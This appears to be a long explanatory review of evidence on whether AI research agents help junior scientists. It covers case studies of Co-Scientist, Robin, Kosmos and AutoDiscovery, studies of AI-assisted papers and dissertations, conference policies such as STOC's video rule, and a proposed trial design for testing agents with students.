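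An AI idea also changed the direction of thinking at Dewpoint Therapeutics, a company that studies the droplet-like clusters that molecules form inside cells. Science and Technology Daily reports that Dewpoint was trying to dissolve these clusters when Co-Scientist suggested gluing them together instead, which might stop cells from reading a gene called MYC. The researchers found the idea attractive in principle, but that is only a judgment of an untested idea, and Si and colleagues showed that enthusiasm for such AI ideas can fade quickly.

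### Robin and the results of its own experiments

Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin also analyses the data from the experiments it proposes. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin combines three agents. Crow searches the literature, Falcon evaluates possible drugs and Finch analyses data. After a broad search, Robin proposed helping the cells that support the retina to clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. It assessed candidate molecules, and people tested ten of them in the laboratory. Finch found that the compound Y-27632 increased the cells' uptake of debris.

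Robin then proposed measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with Y-27632. People did the experiment, and Finch picked out ABCA1, a gene that helps move fats out of cells. Robin also used the results of the first tests to suggest more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma, another eye disease.

According to Rodriques and colleagues, Robin produced all the hypotheses, experiment choices, data analyses and main figures, while people did the physical work. That would put Robin closer to autonomous mode than to a co-pilot. But Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Robin and Co-Scientist both describe their systems as collaborators and expect a scientist always to be involved.

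FutureHouse could check the analysis separately from the biology. Clinical Laboratory International reported that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Robin's analyses. This matters to a cell biologist who can run a gene-activity experiment but has never analysed one, and who could otherwise wait weeks for a specialist. But agreement on the analysis doesn't show that ripasudil prevents blindness, which would take animal studies and clinical trials, and the rise in ABCA1 doesn't prove how the treatment works.

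The Robin study also lacks a comparison with another way of choosing the drugs. Rodriques and colleagues say they went from the idea of building Robin to submitting the paper in two and a half months. That is fast, but an eye researcher might also have found a promising compound among ten well-chosen candidates. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both Nature papers deal only with biology and mostly with simple hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that". Such hypotheses suit agents well because the literature is enormous and the test is fairly clear.

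Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, told Science and Technology Daily that experimental plans written by AI often look complete but are unreliable. He compared a person following one to an inexperienced cook making a soufflé from a recipe. A junior researcher whose experiment fails may not know whether the hypothesis, the plan or their own technique was at fault. A group led from Stanford and Princeton is trying to help by connecting agents to smart glasses, so that the system can monitor the bench work and warn the researcher when a procedure goes wrong.

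### One neglected column in 30 million rows

A single piece of expert knowledge can change a project's outcome. Science and Technology Daily describes a Stanford molecular geneticist who gave an agent called Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished between two kinds of DNA region. After the geneticist corrected it, the analysis revealed a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

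Mitchener and colleagues (2025) designed Kosmos to take a dataset and an open-ended objective and work for up to 12 hours, alternating between reading papers and analysing data. By stepping in, the geneticist used this autonomous system as a co-pilot. Left alone, it would presumably have produced a finished report without the column.

An invented example shows how one column can hide an effect. Suppose a chemical mark on DNA is 20 percent more common in cancer cells than in healthy cells in one kind of region, and 20 percent less common in the other. If both kinds contribute equally to the data, the average over all regions shows no difference. The code and the average are correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that cancer does not affect the mark.

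The geneticist could spot the omission because they knew what the column meant. A first-year student, or a computer scientist who had downloaded the data, might miss it. Either could guard against this by asking the agent to list every column it had not used and explain why, then showing the list to someone in the field, who would need only minutes to check it.

The newspaper's short account leaves out how long the geneticist took to notice the problem, how anyone checked the discovery, and whether a conventional analysis would have found it. A person who knew that the column mattered would probably have included it from the beginning and avoided the agent's mistake. The agent's useful contribution may have been to search more combinations than the geneticist had time to try. Some patterns will appear by chance in a search that large, so a sensible check is to rerun the analysis with the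 region labels shuffled at random.

### A builder who gave up on full autonomy

A less enthusiastic account comes from amberljc, who built Curie, an agent meant to run scientific experiments without human help. *Build AI Co-Scientists That Actually Help*, amberljc's post from around the time Kosmos appeared, concludes from user studies and personal experience that Curie's usefulness is "very limited".

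The developer had also tried to reproduce a published "AI scientist" system as a shortcut for a tedious analysis. Its output did not fit the research topic, and the developer did all the work by hand. In the developer's account, the main problem is that a system that delivers everything at once takes a lot of work to check. A small mistake in cleaning the data can affect every later step, and by the time the user first sees it, it is buried in thousands of lines of code.

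Developers rarely call their own agents disappointing, which makes the testimony more credible. However, the post gives no numbers from the user studies, and the developer now argues for a different kind of agent, which works in small steps the user can inspect and edit. One experiment cited in support compared a normal chatbot with two interfaces that split data analysis into steps or phases. People using the split versions felt more in control and found it easier to correct the AI.

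The post also cites a study by Brodeur and colleagues, in which teams checked whether they could reproduce published research. Teams that used AI as an assistant did about as well as teams without it, and both did much better than teams in which the AI led. This is good evidence against letting the AI lead, but it is weaker support for collaboration than the developer suggests in calling it strong evidence. Working with AI in small steps may avoid the damage that full autonomy does without improving on what teams achieve without AI.

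### A paper in 100 minutes

People using AI together can run into problems that a lone user does not have. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) asked twelve AI researchers, in three teams, to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes on how to track the evolution of a research idea and find the gaps in it. The researchers already knew the tools (Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot) and could use them freely. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded what the team did with the AI's answers.

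| What the team did with the answer | Logged interactions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it | 1 |
| Modified it | 5 |
| Rejected it | 0 |
| No decision recorded | 27 |

The log is not enough to conclude that the teams used 27 answers without checking them. Someone could have read an answer and discarded it without saying so, or the observer could have been too busy to write down the decision. The total of 33 also looks low. It is 11 per team, or about one every nine minutes, for four people who could each have been typing to an AI. The log probably omits many private exchanges.

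The participants' own comments are more convincing. All three teams complained that they could not keep up with the AI's output, and two said they had pressed on instead of checking it. About half an hour in, one of those teams decided not to use AI to design its experiment, the stage at which a mistake would be hardest to undo. These experienced users gave up speed for control, which is close to what the cost model implies for a task where missed errors have serious consequences.

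The teams also struggled to combine their work. One participant wrote that AI multiplies personal work but not teamwork. In one team, Claude's draft summary of the hypothesis was full of unexplained acronyms, and the other members found it hard to understand. Members of another team waited while somebody picked a dataset. When Sankaran and Banerjee asked the teams what they would change, every team wanted to do the stages one after another instead of in parallel, and nobody asked for a better model.

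This could matter a great deal for a student in a group where everyone has an agent. A student who sits beside a postdoc hears why the postdoc rejects an idea, but sees only the final choice if the postdoc rejects it in a private chat. Sankaran and Banerjee propose tools that show a team's assumptions and unresolved disagreements to all its members and require the group to evaluate the AI's output together at certain points. They did not build or test such a tool, but a laboratory could try something similar with a shared document and a half-hour meeting.

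The paper's full title says that the AI worked and the research did not, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Nobody independent scored the teams' papers, and nobody scored the complete draft that an automated system produced on the same question during the session. Sankaran and Banerjee are much more careful in the text. They call the session a pilot for generating hypotheses and acknowledge that, because no group worked without AI, they cannot separate the effects of AI from those of the 100-minute deadline. Four people writing a paper in that time would probably skip some checking even without AI.

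### Whose experiences reach print

Published accounts can make agents seem more helpful than they are, because a scientist who tries one for a week and gives up has little reason to write about it. Suppose that 100 laboratories try an agent and it helps 10 of them. If 80 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures led to published accounts, readers would see 8 successes and 4 or 5 failures. Almost two-thirds of the accounts would be positive, although the agent failed in 90 of the 100 laboratories.

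The companies also choose many of the users. Anthropic gave early access to Claude Science to two of the three scientists whose verdicts appeared in The Scientist, and Google worked with the Imperial and Stanford teams. These scientists still criticised the tools. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, for example, found occasional mistakes in Claude Science's literature reviews and thought it needed to judge the quality of papers better. But a company is unlikely to choose a laboratory without suitable data, time or interest in AI.

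Most of the people in these accounts are also senior. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes testers ranging from doctoral students to Nobel laureates, but the best-known stories about Co-Scientist feature professors. Seniority affects how useful the same output is. Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Scientist that Claude Science very often suggests the three next steps he already had in mind, plus a couple he had not thought of. If his own ideas are missing, he knows to distrust the list, but a student who has no ideas yet cannot check it this way.

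Shadow evaluations avoid some of this selection because the researchers choose the questions first and report every result. Laboratories could do something similar by announcing in advance which projects will use an agent, then reporting on all of them, including the ones they abandon.

Agents learn about science from papers, which seldom report failed experiments. Clinical Laboratory International notes that both Nature papers call for better access to negative results. An agent that has no record of a drug's failure may suggest the drug again, and a newcomer to the field is least likely to have heard that it failed.

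### Students with an agent that looks for surprises

Accounts of students using agents are much rarer. *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, describes how students at the University of Washington tried Ai2's agent AutoDiscovery in spring 2026. Twenty-five teams proposed a dataset and a question. The organisers selected ten projects, and students from the other teams joined them. The students then worked with the agent for several weeks.

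AutoDiscovery proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them. It then lists the results in order of "Bayesian surprise", a measure of how far the data moved the model away from its expectations. For a simple claim that is either true or false, the standard measure is

surprise = q log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the model's probability for the claim before it was given the data, and q is its probability afterwards. If the data raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the surprise is only about 0.02. If they raise it from 0.1 to 0.8, the surprise is about 2, and the result goes near the top of the list. Mislabelled data can shift the probability just as much as a discovery can, so the students had to work out whether each surprise came from a real effect, a coincidence or a fault in the data.

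A group of students working on lithium batteries found a correlation suggesting that regular tests of a battery's health may make it age faster. The same correlation could appear if researchers had more often tested batteries that were already failing, and the students would need a controlled experiment to tell which explanation is right. The result is still a valuable lead because it points to a specific next experiment.

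Another group was designing proteins that switch on in response to light, which requires inserting a light-sensitive segment at the right place. AutoDiscovery found that successful insertions were attached at a few strong points rather than many weak ones. The pattern held for every design the group had tested in the laboratory, and it fitted a known principle of how proteins bind. But if the agent had found the pattern in those same designs, the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, and the group would need to use the pattern to predict the results of new designs.

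One group used AutoDiscovery to analyse data on 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations. About half of the agent's hypotheses made no sense, and none was worth pursuing. The students blamed the simulated data, because AutoDiscovery measures surprise against expectations about the real world. When the agent analysed real reactor measurements, it produced about 15 possible leads, which the students then had to check for physical plausibility.

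Their explanation may be incomplete, because another group did get an interesting lead from six million simulations of polymers, which are long-chain molecules. The lead was an apparent exception to an old rule about when two methods of estimating an atom's charge disagree. The students traced the rule back to the original paper and found no published explanation for the exception. The agent can evidently find leads in some simulated data, so something particular to the reactor dataset may have mattered too.

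Ai2 makes AutoDiscovery, and its account relies mostly on its own words and those of the instructor, Luna Yue Huang. It describes only four of the ten projects, but includes a clear failure. Ai2 reports that students across the projects agreed that the agent was most useful for suggesting things they might not have thought to test, and that judging its evidence demanded more of them and took scientific experience.

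The students also had unusually good conditions. Instructors helped some of them narrow their datasets, and the assignment required them to assess the agent's reasoning. A student working alone on a deadline might have written up the most surprising result without checking it. The class had no comparison group and no later test without AI, so nobody knows how much the students learned. The reactor group may have learned the most, because it had to find out why the agent had failed.

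## What papers and dissertations written with AI reveal

Databases of papers and dissertations cover nearly everyone who publishes or earns a doctorate, whereas case reports and class projects cover a few dozen people at most. Researchers can use these databases to compare the output, quality of work and careers of people who use AI with those of people who don't. But a finished paper contains little information about how its authors worked, so researchers have to infer AI use from the text. They then have to work out whether AI caused the differences they find or whether its users were different to begin with.

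### More papers and earlier promotion

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version published in *Nature* in January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to recognise, from a paper's title and abstract, research that used AI, and its labels largely matched those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75 percent of the total.

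Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Hao and colleagues, who treat the last author of a paper as the project's leader, estimate that junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years to become project leaders, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

Very little of this concerns agents, because "AI" in this study mostly means older and narrower tools, such as neural networks that recognise images. The study counts a biologist who trained an image classifier in 2017 as a user, but not one who had an agent write all the code in 2025 and didn't mention it in the abstract. The career data are older still. Hao and colleagues left out everyone who published anything after 2022, so the 1.37 years describe people who had stopped publishing before they could have used an agent.

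AI also may not have caused these differences. Laboratories with large datasets and plenty of money find it easier both to adopt AI and to publish. In the career data, a scientist counts as an "AI user" after publishing at least one paper that used AI. This definition adds another bias, because prolific scientists have more chances to meet it.

Suppose AI has no effect and 0.75 percent of papers use it at random. Half of all scientists write 10 papers in their career and half write 30. The chance of having used AI in at least one paper is about 7 percent for a scientist with 10 papers and 20 percent for one with 30. The "AI users" would average about 25 papers and everyone else about 19, a gap of 28 percent. This is far smaller than a threefold difference, so this bias can't be the whole explanation. But it also affects the comparison of careers, since someone who leaves research after two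 papers has had little chance to become a user.

Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage among those who used AI, so they conclude that AI itself contributes. But they concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and a student can't infer from their results that taking up AI would triple their output.

Papers that used AI also had smaller teams, and most of the difference was in junior scientists. These teams averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other papers, while the number of established scientists was only slightly lower (3.58 compared with 4.01). This may be because computational projects need fewer people than laboratory ones. Still, although the juniors who used AI advanced faster, their projects had room for fewer juniors.

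Agents could affect far more fields than those earlier tools did, because they do more general work. Fengli Xu, who co-wrote the study, asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, would help their research. Few people raise a hand, Brown reports in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (2026), but 80 to 90 percent say yes when Xu offers them a junior doctoral student instead.

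### Do the topics get narrower?

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics the papers covered. They used a model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar topics close together. They then drew batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the width of the region each batch covered. The AI batches were 4.63 percent narrower. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less than usual, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

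The main reason seems to be data. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data explained where scientists used AI, while funding and a topic's popularity hardly did. James Evans, a co-author, told Brown that AI is good at finding faint patterns in large datasets, so it draws people to fields that already have them. Evans thinks funders could correct this by paying for data collection in neglected areas.

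Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, which doesn't establish their broader claim that AI is shrinking the range of topics that science studies. AI papers are less than 1 percent of the total, so they can be narrow without narrowing science as a whole, unless AI projects have displaced more unusual ones.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence in the other direction. After Microsoft added an AI chat to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, people who reached a large archive of preprints through Bing opened books 26.3 percent more often than those who came from Google, and the papers they opened were newer and less cited. Scientists who began writing with LLMs also cited slightly newer work, and did not cite famous papers more than before. Both studies could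 be right, since a scientist can read widely and still choose a problem with plenty of data.

Agents might also narrow research by giving similar ideas to everyone who asks. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested this with five systems for generating ideas, including versions of Agent Laboratory and Co-Scientist, each running on five different LLMs. They gave a system five related papers and asked for a new research idea. Four of the systems could also search for more literature. They repeated this many times in 155 research areas, from wastewater treatment to heavy-ion physics, and collected 219,655 ideas.

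They measured the breadth of a set of ideas by turning each idea into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in space, and comparing every pair:

breadth = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two ideas)

Two ideas that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
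| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers in the same areas. Switching tools would not have helped much, because the average distance was only 0.572 between ideas from different systems and 0.570 between ideas from different LLMs. A supervisor whose five students consult five different agents may still get several very similar proposals.

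Only 10.5 percent of the ideas contained a research question that was missing from the starting papers, but 90.4 percent contained a new method. Given five papers on recognising birds by their calls, an agent that followed this pattern would usually suggest a better classifier and seldom suggest studying whether birds call less often near roads.

Some of the gap comes from the study's design. The human papers used to measure distance needed to cite only one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, whereas the agent was given all five. Text from one model in one format may also look alike because of style. Four of the five LLMs were small open models, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced an even narrower set of ideas (0.518, compared with 0.585 for human papers). Tang and Yang estimated that GPT-5.4's ideas lay in areas with about as many citations as later human work, while the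 other models' ideas lay in less cited areas.

No scientist helped choose or improve these ideas. In OpenAI's usage records, scientists usually brought their own ideas to ChatGPT, so they would avoid part of this effect. A student who has no question yet and takes the agent's first suggestion would experience the full effect.

### When good prose stopped being a good sign

Kusumegi and colleagues mainly studied how much scientists write and how good it is. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover physics, mathematics, computing, biology and the social sciences. To detect LLM use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, noted which words became more or less common, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They dated each author's adoption of LLMs from the first paper that showed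 this pattern.

After adopting LLMs, authors posted 36.2 percent more papers on arXiv, 52.9 percent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted them. The increase was largest for people who probably had to write in a second language. It ranged from 43.0 to 89.3 percent, depending on the server, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 23.7 to 46.2 percent among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is the pattern one would expect if LLMs remove a language barrier.

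The percentages are less reliable than they look. A scientist is counted as an adopter only after posting a paper, so the adoption date tends to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown causation. More preprints also may not mean more results, because an author can split the same work into smaller papers.

To study quality, they measured how complex the prose was, using the standard Flesch formula for how easy a text is to read:

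reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 56, while one with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign, so a higher number meant more complex writing. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

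Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have been published after peer review if they showed no sign of an LLM, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. This pattern held on all three servers and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Unlike publication, those scores do not depend on how quickly a journal works.

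Long words and long sentences are an imperfect measure of polish, but promotional language showed the same reversal. This is probably because dense, precise prose used to take effort and a command of the subject, and anyone can now produce it with an LLM. Among LLM users, complex prose may even be a sign that the author left most of the writing to the model. Reviewers may also have disliked how such prose sounds, in which case the lower scores partly reflect taste.

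This is the best evidence so far that polished writing is no longer a guide to merit, and it comes from models far weaker than today's. Supervisors no longer have much reason to take a fluent draft as a sign that the student understands the work. Editors have a similar problem, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they may judge papers by the author's reputation and university instead. Junior researchers, and the second-language writers whom LLMs helped, would then lose some of what they had gained.

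### AI writing in doctoral dissertations

A dissertation is supposed to show that a student can do research independently. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) collected the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned STEM doctorates at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and checked a sample of complete dissertations to confirm that those with AI-written abstracts usually contained AI writing elsewhere too.

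The AI-text detector Pangram found no AI writing in abstracts from before 2023. It flagged 1.7 percent of abstracts from 2023, 18.8 percent from 2025 and 29.4 percent from the first five months of 2026, according to China Science Daily's summary of a report in Nature. The figure was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36 percent. Pangram classified 90 percent of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated. AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries and at lower-ranked programmes.

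Philosophy students use AI less than STEM students. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the same team, at Weinberg's request, found AI writing in 1.3 percent of philosophy dissertations from 2024, 7.8 percent from 2025 and 11.1 percent of those available so far from 2026.

These numbers depend on the detector, which seldom accuses anyone wrongly but misses a good deal. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a test in which Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. When LLMs had rewritten the abstracts, Pangram labelled 26.5 percent of those in the social sciences as fully human, and 45.2 percent of those in the health sciences. A rough correction, ignoring the rare false alarms, is

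true share = share flagged ÷ (1 − share missed)

If Pangram missed dissertation abstracts at those rates, the true share for 2026 would be 40 to 54 percent. This correction may be too large, since abstracts an LLM wrote from scratch could be easier to catch than rewritten ones. The miss rate also varied greatly with the LLM version. The rise since 2023 is probably too steep to come from students changing models, but the detector could account for some of the differences between fields.

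Translation is a harder problem because a student who writes a chapter in Korean and has an LLM translate it has done the thinking, but the English text may well look AI-generated. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram's documentation for a later version than the one Gross and colleagues used excludes AI translations from what the detector is meant to judge. This could matter a great deal, since students from non-English-speaking countries have the highest rates.

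AI use in writing is a poor measure of AI use in research. It includes a student who spent four years doing lab work and let an LLM write the abstract, but misses one who had an agent run every analysis and then wrote up the results without AI. Gross and colleagues defend the measure because writing forces people to state their ideas precisely, which is often how they discover the gaps in them. If so, the argument that students learn from the work they are tempted to delegate applies to writing too. That is plausible, but the experiment in which programmers learned less with AI tested coding, and a dissertation database can't show what the students understood.

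### Why users end up in industry

Gross and colleagues matched the students to their LinkedIn profiles, looking to their careers for an indirect sign of how well they had learned. Among graduates of the same programme and year, those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Among people who had also done their first degree in the United States, AI users were 17 percent less likely to enter academia and 16 percent more likely to enter industry, according to China Science Daily. For example, if 40 in every 100 non-users went into academia, about 33 in 100 users would.

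One explanation is that relying on AI left students less able to do research, or less able to persuade a hiring committee that they could. Daniel Gross thinks it may weaken the writing and critical thinking students develop by working out their own ideas. But Gross also suggests that students who already plan to leave academia may hand the writing to an AI because no future employer will judge them on it. Comparing students within the same programme and year removes differences between universities, but it doesn't account for which students already planned to leave.

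Camille Dickson-Deane, a researcher in Sydney who was not involved, pointed to the shortage of academic jobs and the better pay in industry. These affect everyone, so they would explain the gap only if they had a stronger effect on the students who used AI. That might be the case if those students were also the ones in a hurry to finish.

The link was weaker among people who took their first degree abroad, perhaps because many of them used AI for help with English, which would reveal little about their plans or training. Most of the AI users graduated in 2025 or 2026, so their profiles can show a first job but not whether they became good scientists. A job in industry is also no sign of failure, since many companies do excellent research.

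Fewer than 5 percent of the 2026 dissertations disclose any use of AI, so at most about one in six of the flagged ones can have done so. Gross and colleagues found policies on using AI in dissertation research at only a few universities, so many students may not have known that anyone expected them to disclose it. Gross and colleagues state that they used Claude Fable 5.1 to draft some passages of their own paper, which they then revised heavily.

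### Asking the author to explain

If neither the prose nor the number of papers reliably shows understanding, the obvious alternative is to question the author. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will try a version of this for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without their authors understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them, and that such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk.

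STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require every submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers will ignore production quality, and a recorded video call is enough. They don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

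The rule is well aimed because it tests something an agent can't do on the author's behalf, but it is fairly easy to get round. An author can rehearse an explanation that an LLM wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask about a step. Someone who understands a proof but is nervous about speaking English may also do worse than a confident speaker who doesn't understand it. STOC calls its policies experiments, and short live interviews with a sample of authors would show whether the videos distinguish those who understand their papers from those who don't.

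STOC also limits each author to five submissions, names the authors and makes the papers public. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any use beyond light editing. The two previous meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC received 1,665, but nobody knows how many it would have received without the limits.

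ICLR has gone further in restricting newcomers. Its submissions tripled from about 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, by STOC's count. It now lets most authors submit up to 20 papers but limits "new authors", who have never published at a major conference in the field, to one. This may reduce submissions, but a doctoral student with two good ideas and no publications has to choose between them, while a professor can still submit 20 weak papers.

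Hiring committees face the same difficulty as conferences, with more at stake for the candidate. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes with approval a proposal from a group of theoretical computer scientists. The group suggests that committees consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, alongside any number of earlier ones. It also suggests that they test how thoroughly the candidate understands those works, for instance through a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the research at a board and answers questions.

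A chalk talk is a better test than a video because the audience can interrupt. Fortnow doubts that AI disclosures and recommendation letters are good alternatives. Candidates will word their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees judge people by them, and many letters now seem to be AI-generated. Fortnow suggests that an AI could interview candidates about their own research, though departments would probably be uneasy about it.

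Limiting the number of papers an applicant can submit is already common in Europe. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes committees that ask each applicant for three papers and read them, and says the German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few chosen publications. Under such a rule, a fourth paper that an agent helped to produce in a week adds nothing to an application. The American proposal is less fair because it sets no limit on work from before July 2026, so a candidate who finished a doctorate in 2024 can list every paper from those years, while a student who starts now can list only three.

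Students are deciding how to spend their time without knowing which rules will apply to them. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Cornell, asks committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to remain valuable, and then to give those activities real weight when they hire.

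## How to test whether an agent helps a junior researcher

A laboratory or graduate programme can test whether an agent helps its students by having them do the same kind of work with and without it. Publication records don't show what students who used an agent would have done without one, so a supervisor can't rely on them to decide whether to give next year's students an agent. The test below takes about three months. Most of the difficulty is in deciding beforehand what would count as help.

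### Stating the claim

To be testable, a claim that an agent helps students must specify the researcher, the task, the agent and the alternative. For example, a bird-ecology group might claim that its first-year doctoral students need 25 percent fewer hours with a particular version of an agent than with their current search engine and chatbot to find out whether a small idea works.

The task here is an idea test, a short trial that shows whether an idea deserves months of work. For example, a researcher might test whether removing wind noise from recordings helps a program recognise birds. Idea tests are short enough to repeat many times, and supporters expect agents to save the most effort on them. Results from this task would be weak evidence of whether the agent helps with writing a literature review.

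The claim should also specify how students will use the agent. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of doctoral researchers, points out that an AI can either support or replace a student's reasoning in the same activity. If the rules leave this open, some students will use the agent to support their reasoning and others to replace it, and the average result may describe neither group. For example, the laboratory could require everyone to write down the result they expect before the agent runs anything.

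In this example, students working without the agent keep their usual chatbot, because few laboratories today are choosing between an agent and no AI at all. Banning chatbots would also lead to the kind of refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. The drawback is that the test measures only what the agent adds to a chatbot.

### Four measures

The main measure is the number of hours a student takes to produce a result that an independent expert accepts. The count starts when the student receives the idea and includes time spent reading and checking the agent's output and repairing any faults the expert finds. Students should record hands-on hours separately from elapsed time, because they may do other work while the agent runs, as some of METR's programmers did. The laboratory should also record the expert's hours, since an agent may save a student's time only by shifting work to a supervisor.

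Some tests will never produce an acceptable result. The laboratory can set a limit of, say, 20 hours and count each of those tests as taking 20 hours. Leaving them out would make whichever way of working failed more often look better than it is.

The next measure is how many serious errors the student misses. An error is serious if it could change the verdict on the idea, and the student has missed it if it is still there when they first hand in the work. To find such errors, the expert has to examine the code and data as well as the summary.

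The laboratory should also record whether the student was right to keep or drop the idea, which requires using ideas whose outcomes are already known. Kirgis and colleagues took the questions for their shadow evaluations from unpublished papers. A laboratory can similarly use its own unpublished results, including those from failed projects. It should separately count the good ideas that students drop, since these mistakes normally stay hidden.

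The last measure is how well students work without AI some weeks later. With someone watching, each student could return to four of their own idea tests, two done with the agent and two without. For each test, they would explain the results, find a bug planted in the code, and adapt the analysis to new data.

Supervision matters because unsupervised test scores can suggest improvement when skills have declined. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics results from before and after ChatGPT's release. On word problems, which are easy to hand to an AI, students did worse in supervised tests but appeared to do better in unsupervised ones.

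The delay matters because a gap measured within minutes might later close or widen. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 people who had AI help with programming tasks and 26 who did not. The AI group scored lower on a quiz about the work at the end of the session, and the gap was about the same 48 hours later. This suggests that the AI group learned less in the first place rather than forgetting faster. Two days is short compared with a doctorate, so testing again after about six weeks would provide new evidence.

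Word count and fluency do not show whether an agent helps, because an LLM can easily increase both without improving the science. Satisfaction is also unreliable, since the programmers in METR's study felt faster with AI when they were slower. The number of papers submitted can rise because researchers split their work into more papers or submit weaker ones, and agents make both easier. A laboratory may still want to ask whether students like the agent, because they will stop using one they hate.

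Polished writing can easily affect a trial's main results. *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity* (Huang, Long and Pi, 2025) describes a large registered trial, planned for about 400 economics students, who write English research proposals in at most two hours each. The trial is carefully controlled, with everyone first writing a proposal without AI and screen recordings used to enforce the ban. But the main outcomes include grammatical errors and output per unit of time, and nobody carries out the proposals. Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of AI ideas fell once people had carried out the ideas, so a better score for a proposal would be weak evidence of better research.

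### Twelve students and twelve ideas

Suppose a programme has 12 students and 12 ideas whose results are already known, and half the ideas worked. Each student tests every idea, one a week, in a random order. A computer randomly chooses which six ideas each student tests with the agent and which six without it, so that each idea is tested six times with the agent and six times without. This produces 144 tests, 72 with the agent and 72 without, from only 12 ideas.

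The supervisor chooses the ideas, so students cannot hold back the ones they would hate to test without the agent. Everyone should agree on the list before the computer randomly assigns the ideas, and students should forecast how long each test would take them without the agent. Adjusting for such forecasts made Becker and colleagues' estimate considerably more precise.

Students must not discuss the ideas until everyone has finished, which may be the hardest rule to enforce in a shared office. Some will also use AI when it is forbidden. Becker and colleagues checked screen recordings of 54 tasks where AI was forbidden and found that programmers had used it in 3, at least once apparently by accident. Violations at that rate would make the agent look only slightly less useful than it is.

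The graders should not know which tests involved the agent. Students can hand in every test in the same short form, with one figure, the code and a verdict. The agent's style may still show, so the graders should also guess which tests used it. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and their judgements deserve less trust. The record of whether students were right to keep or drop each idea would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the graders' opinions.

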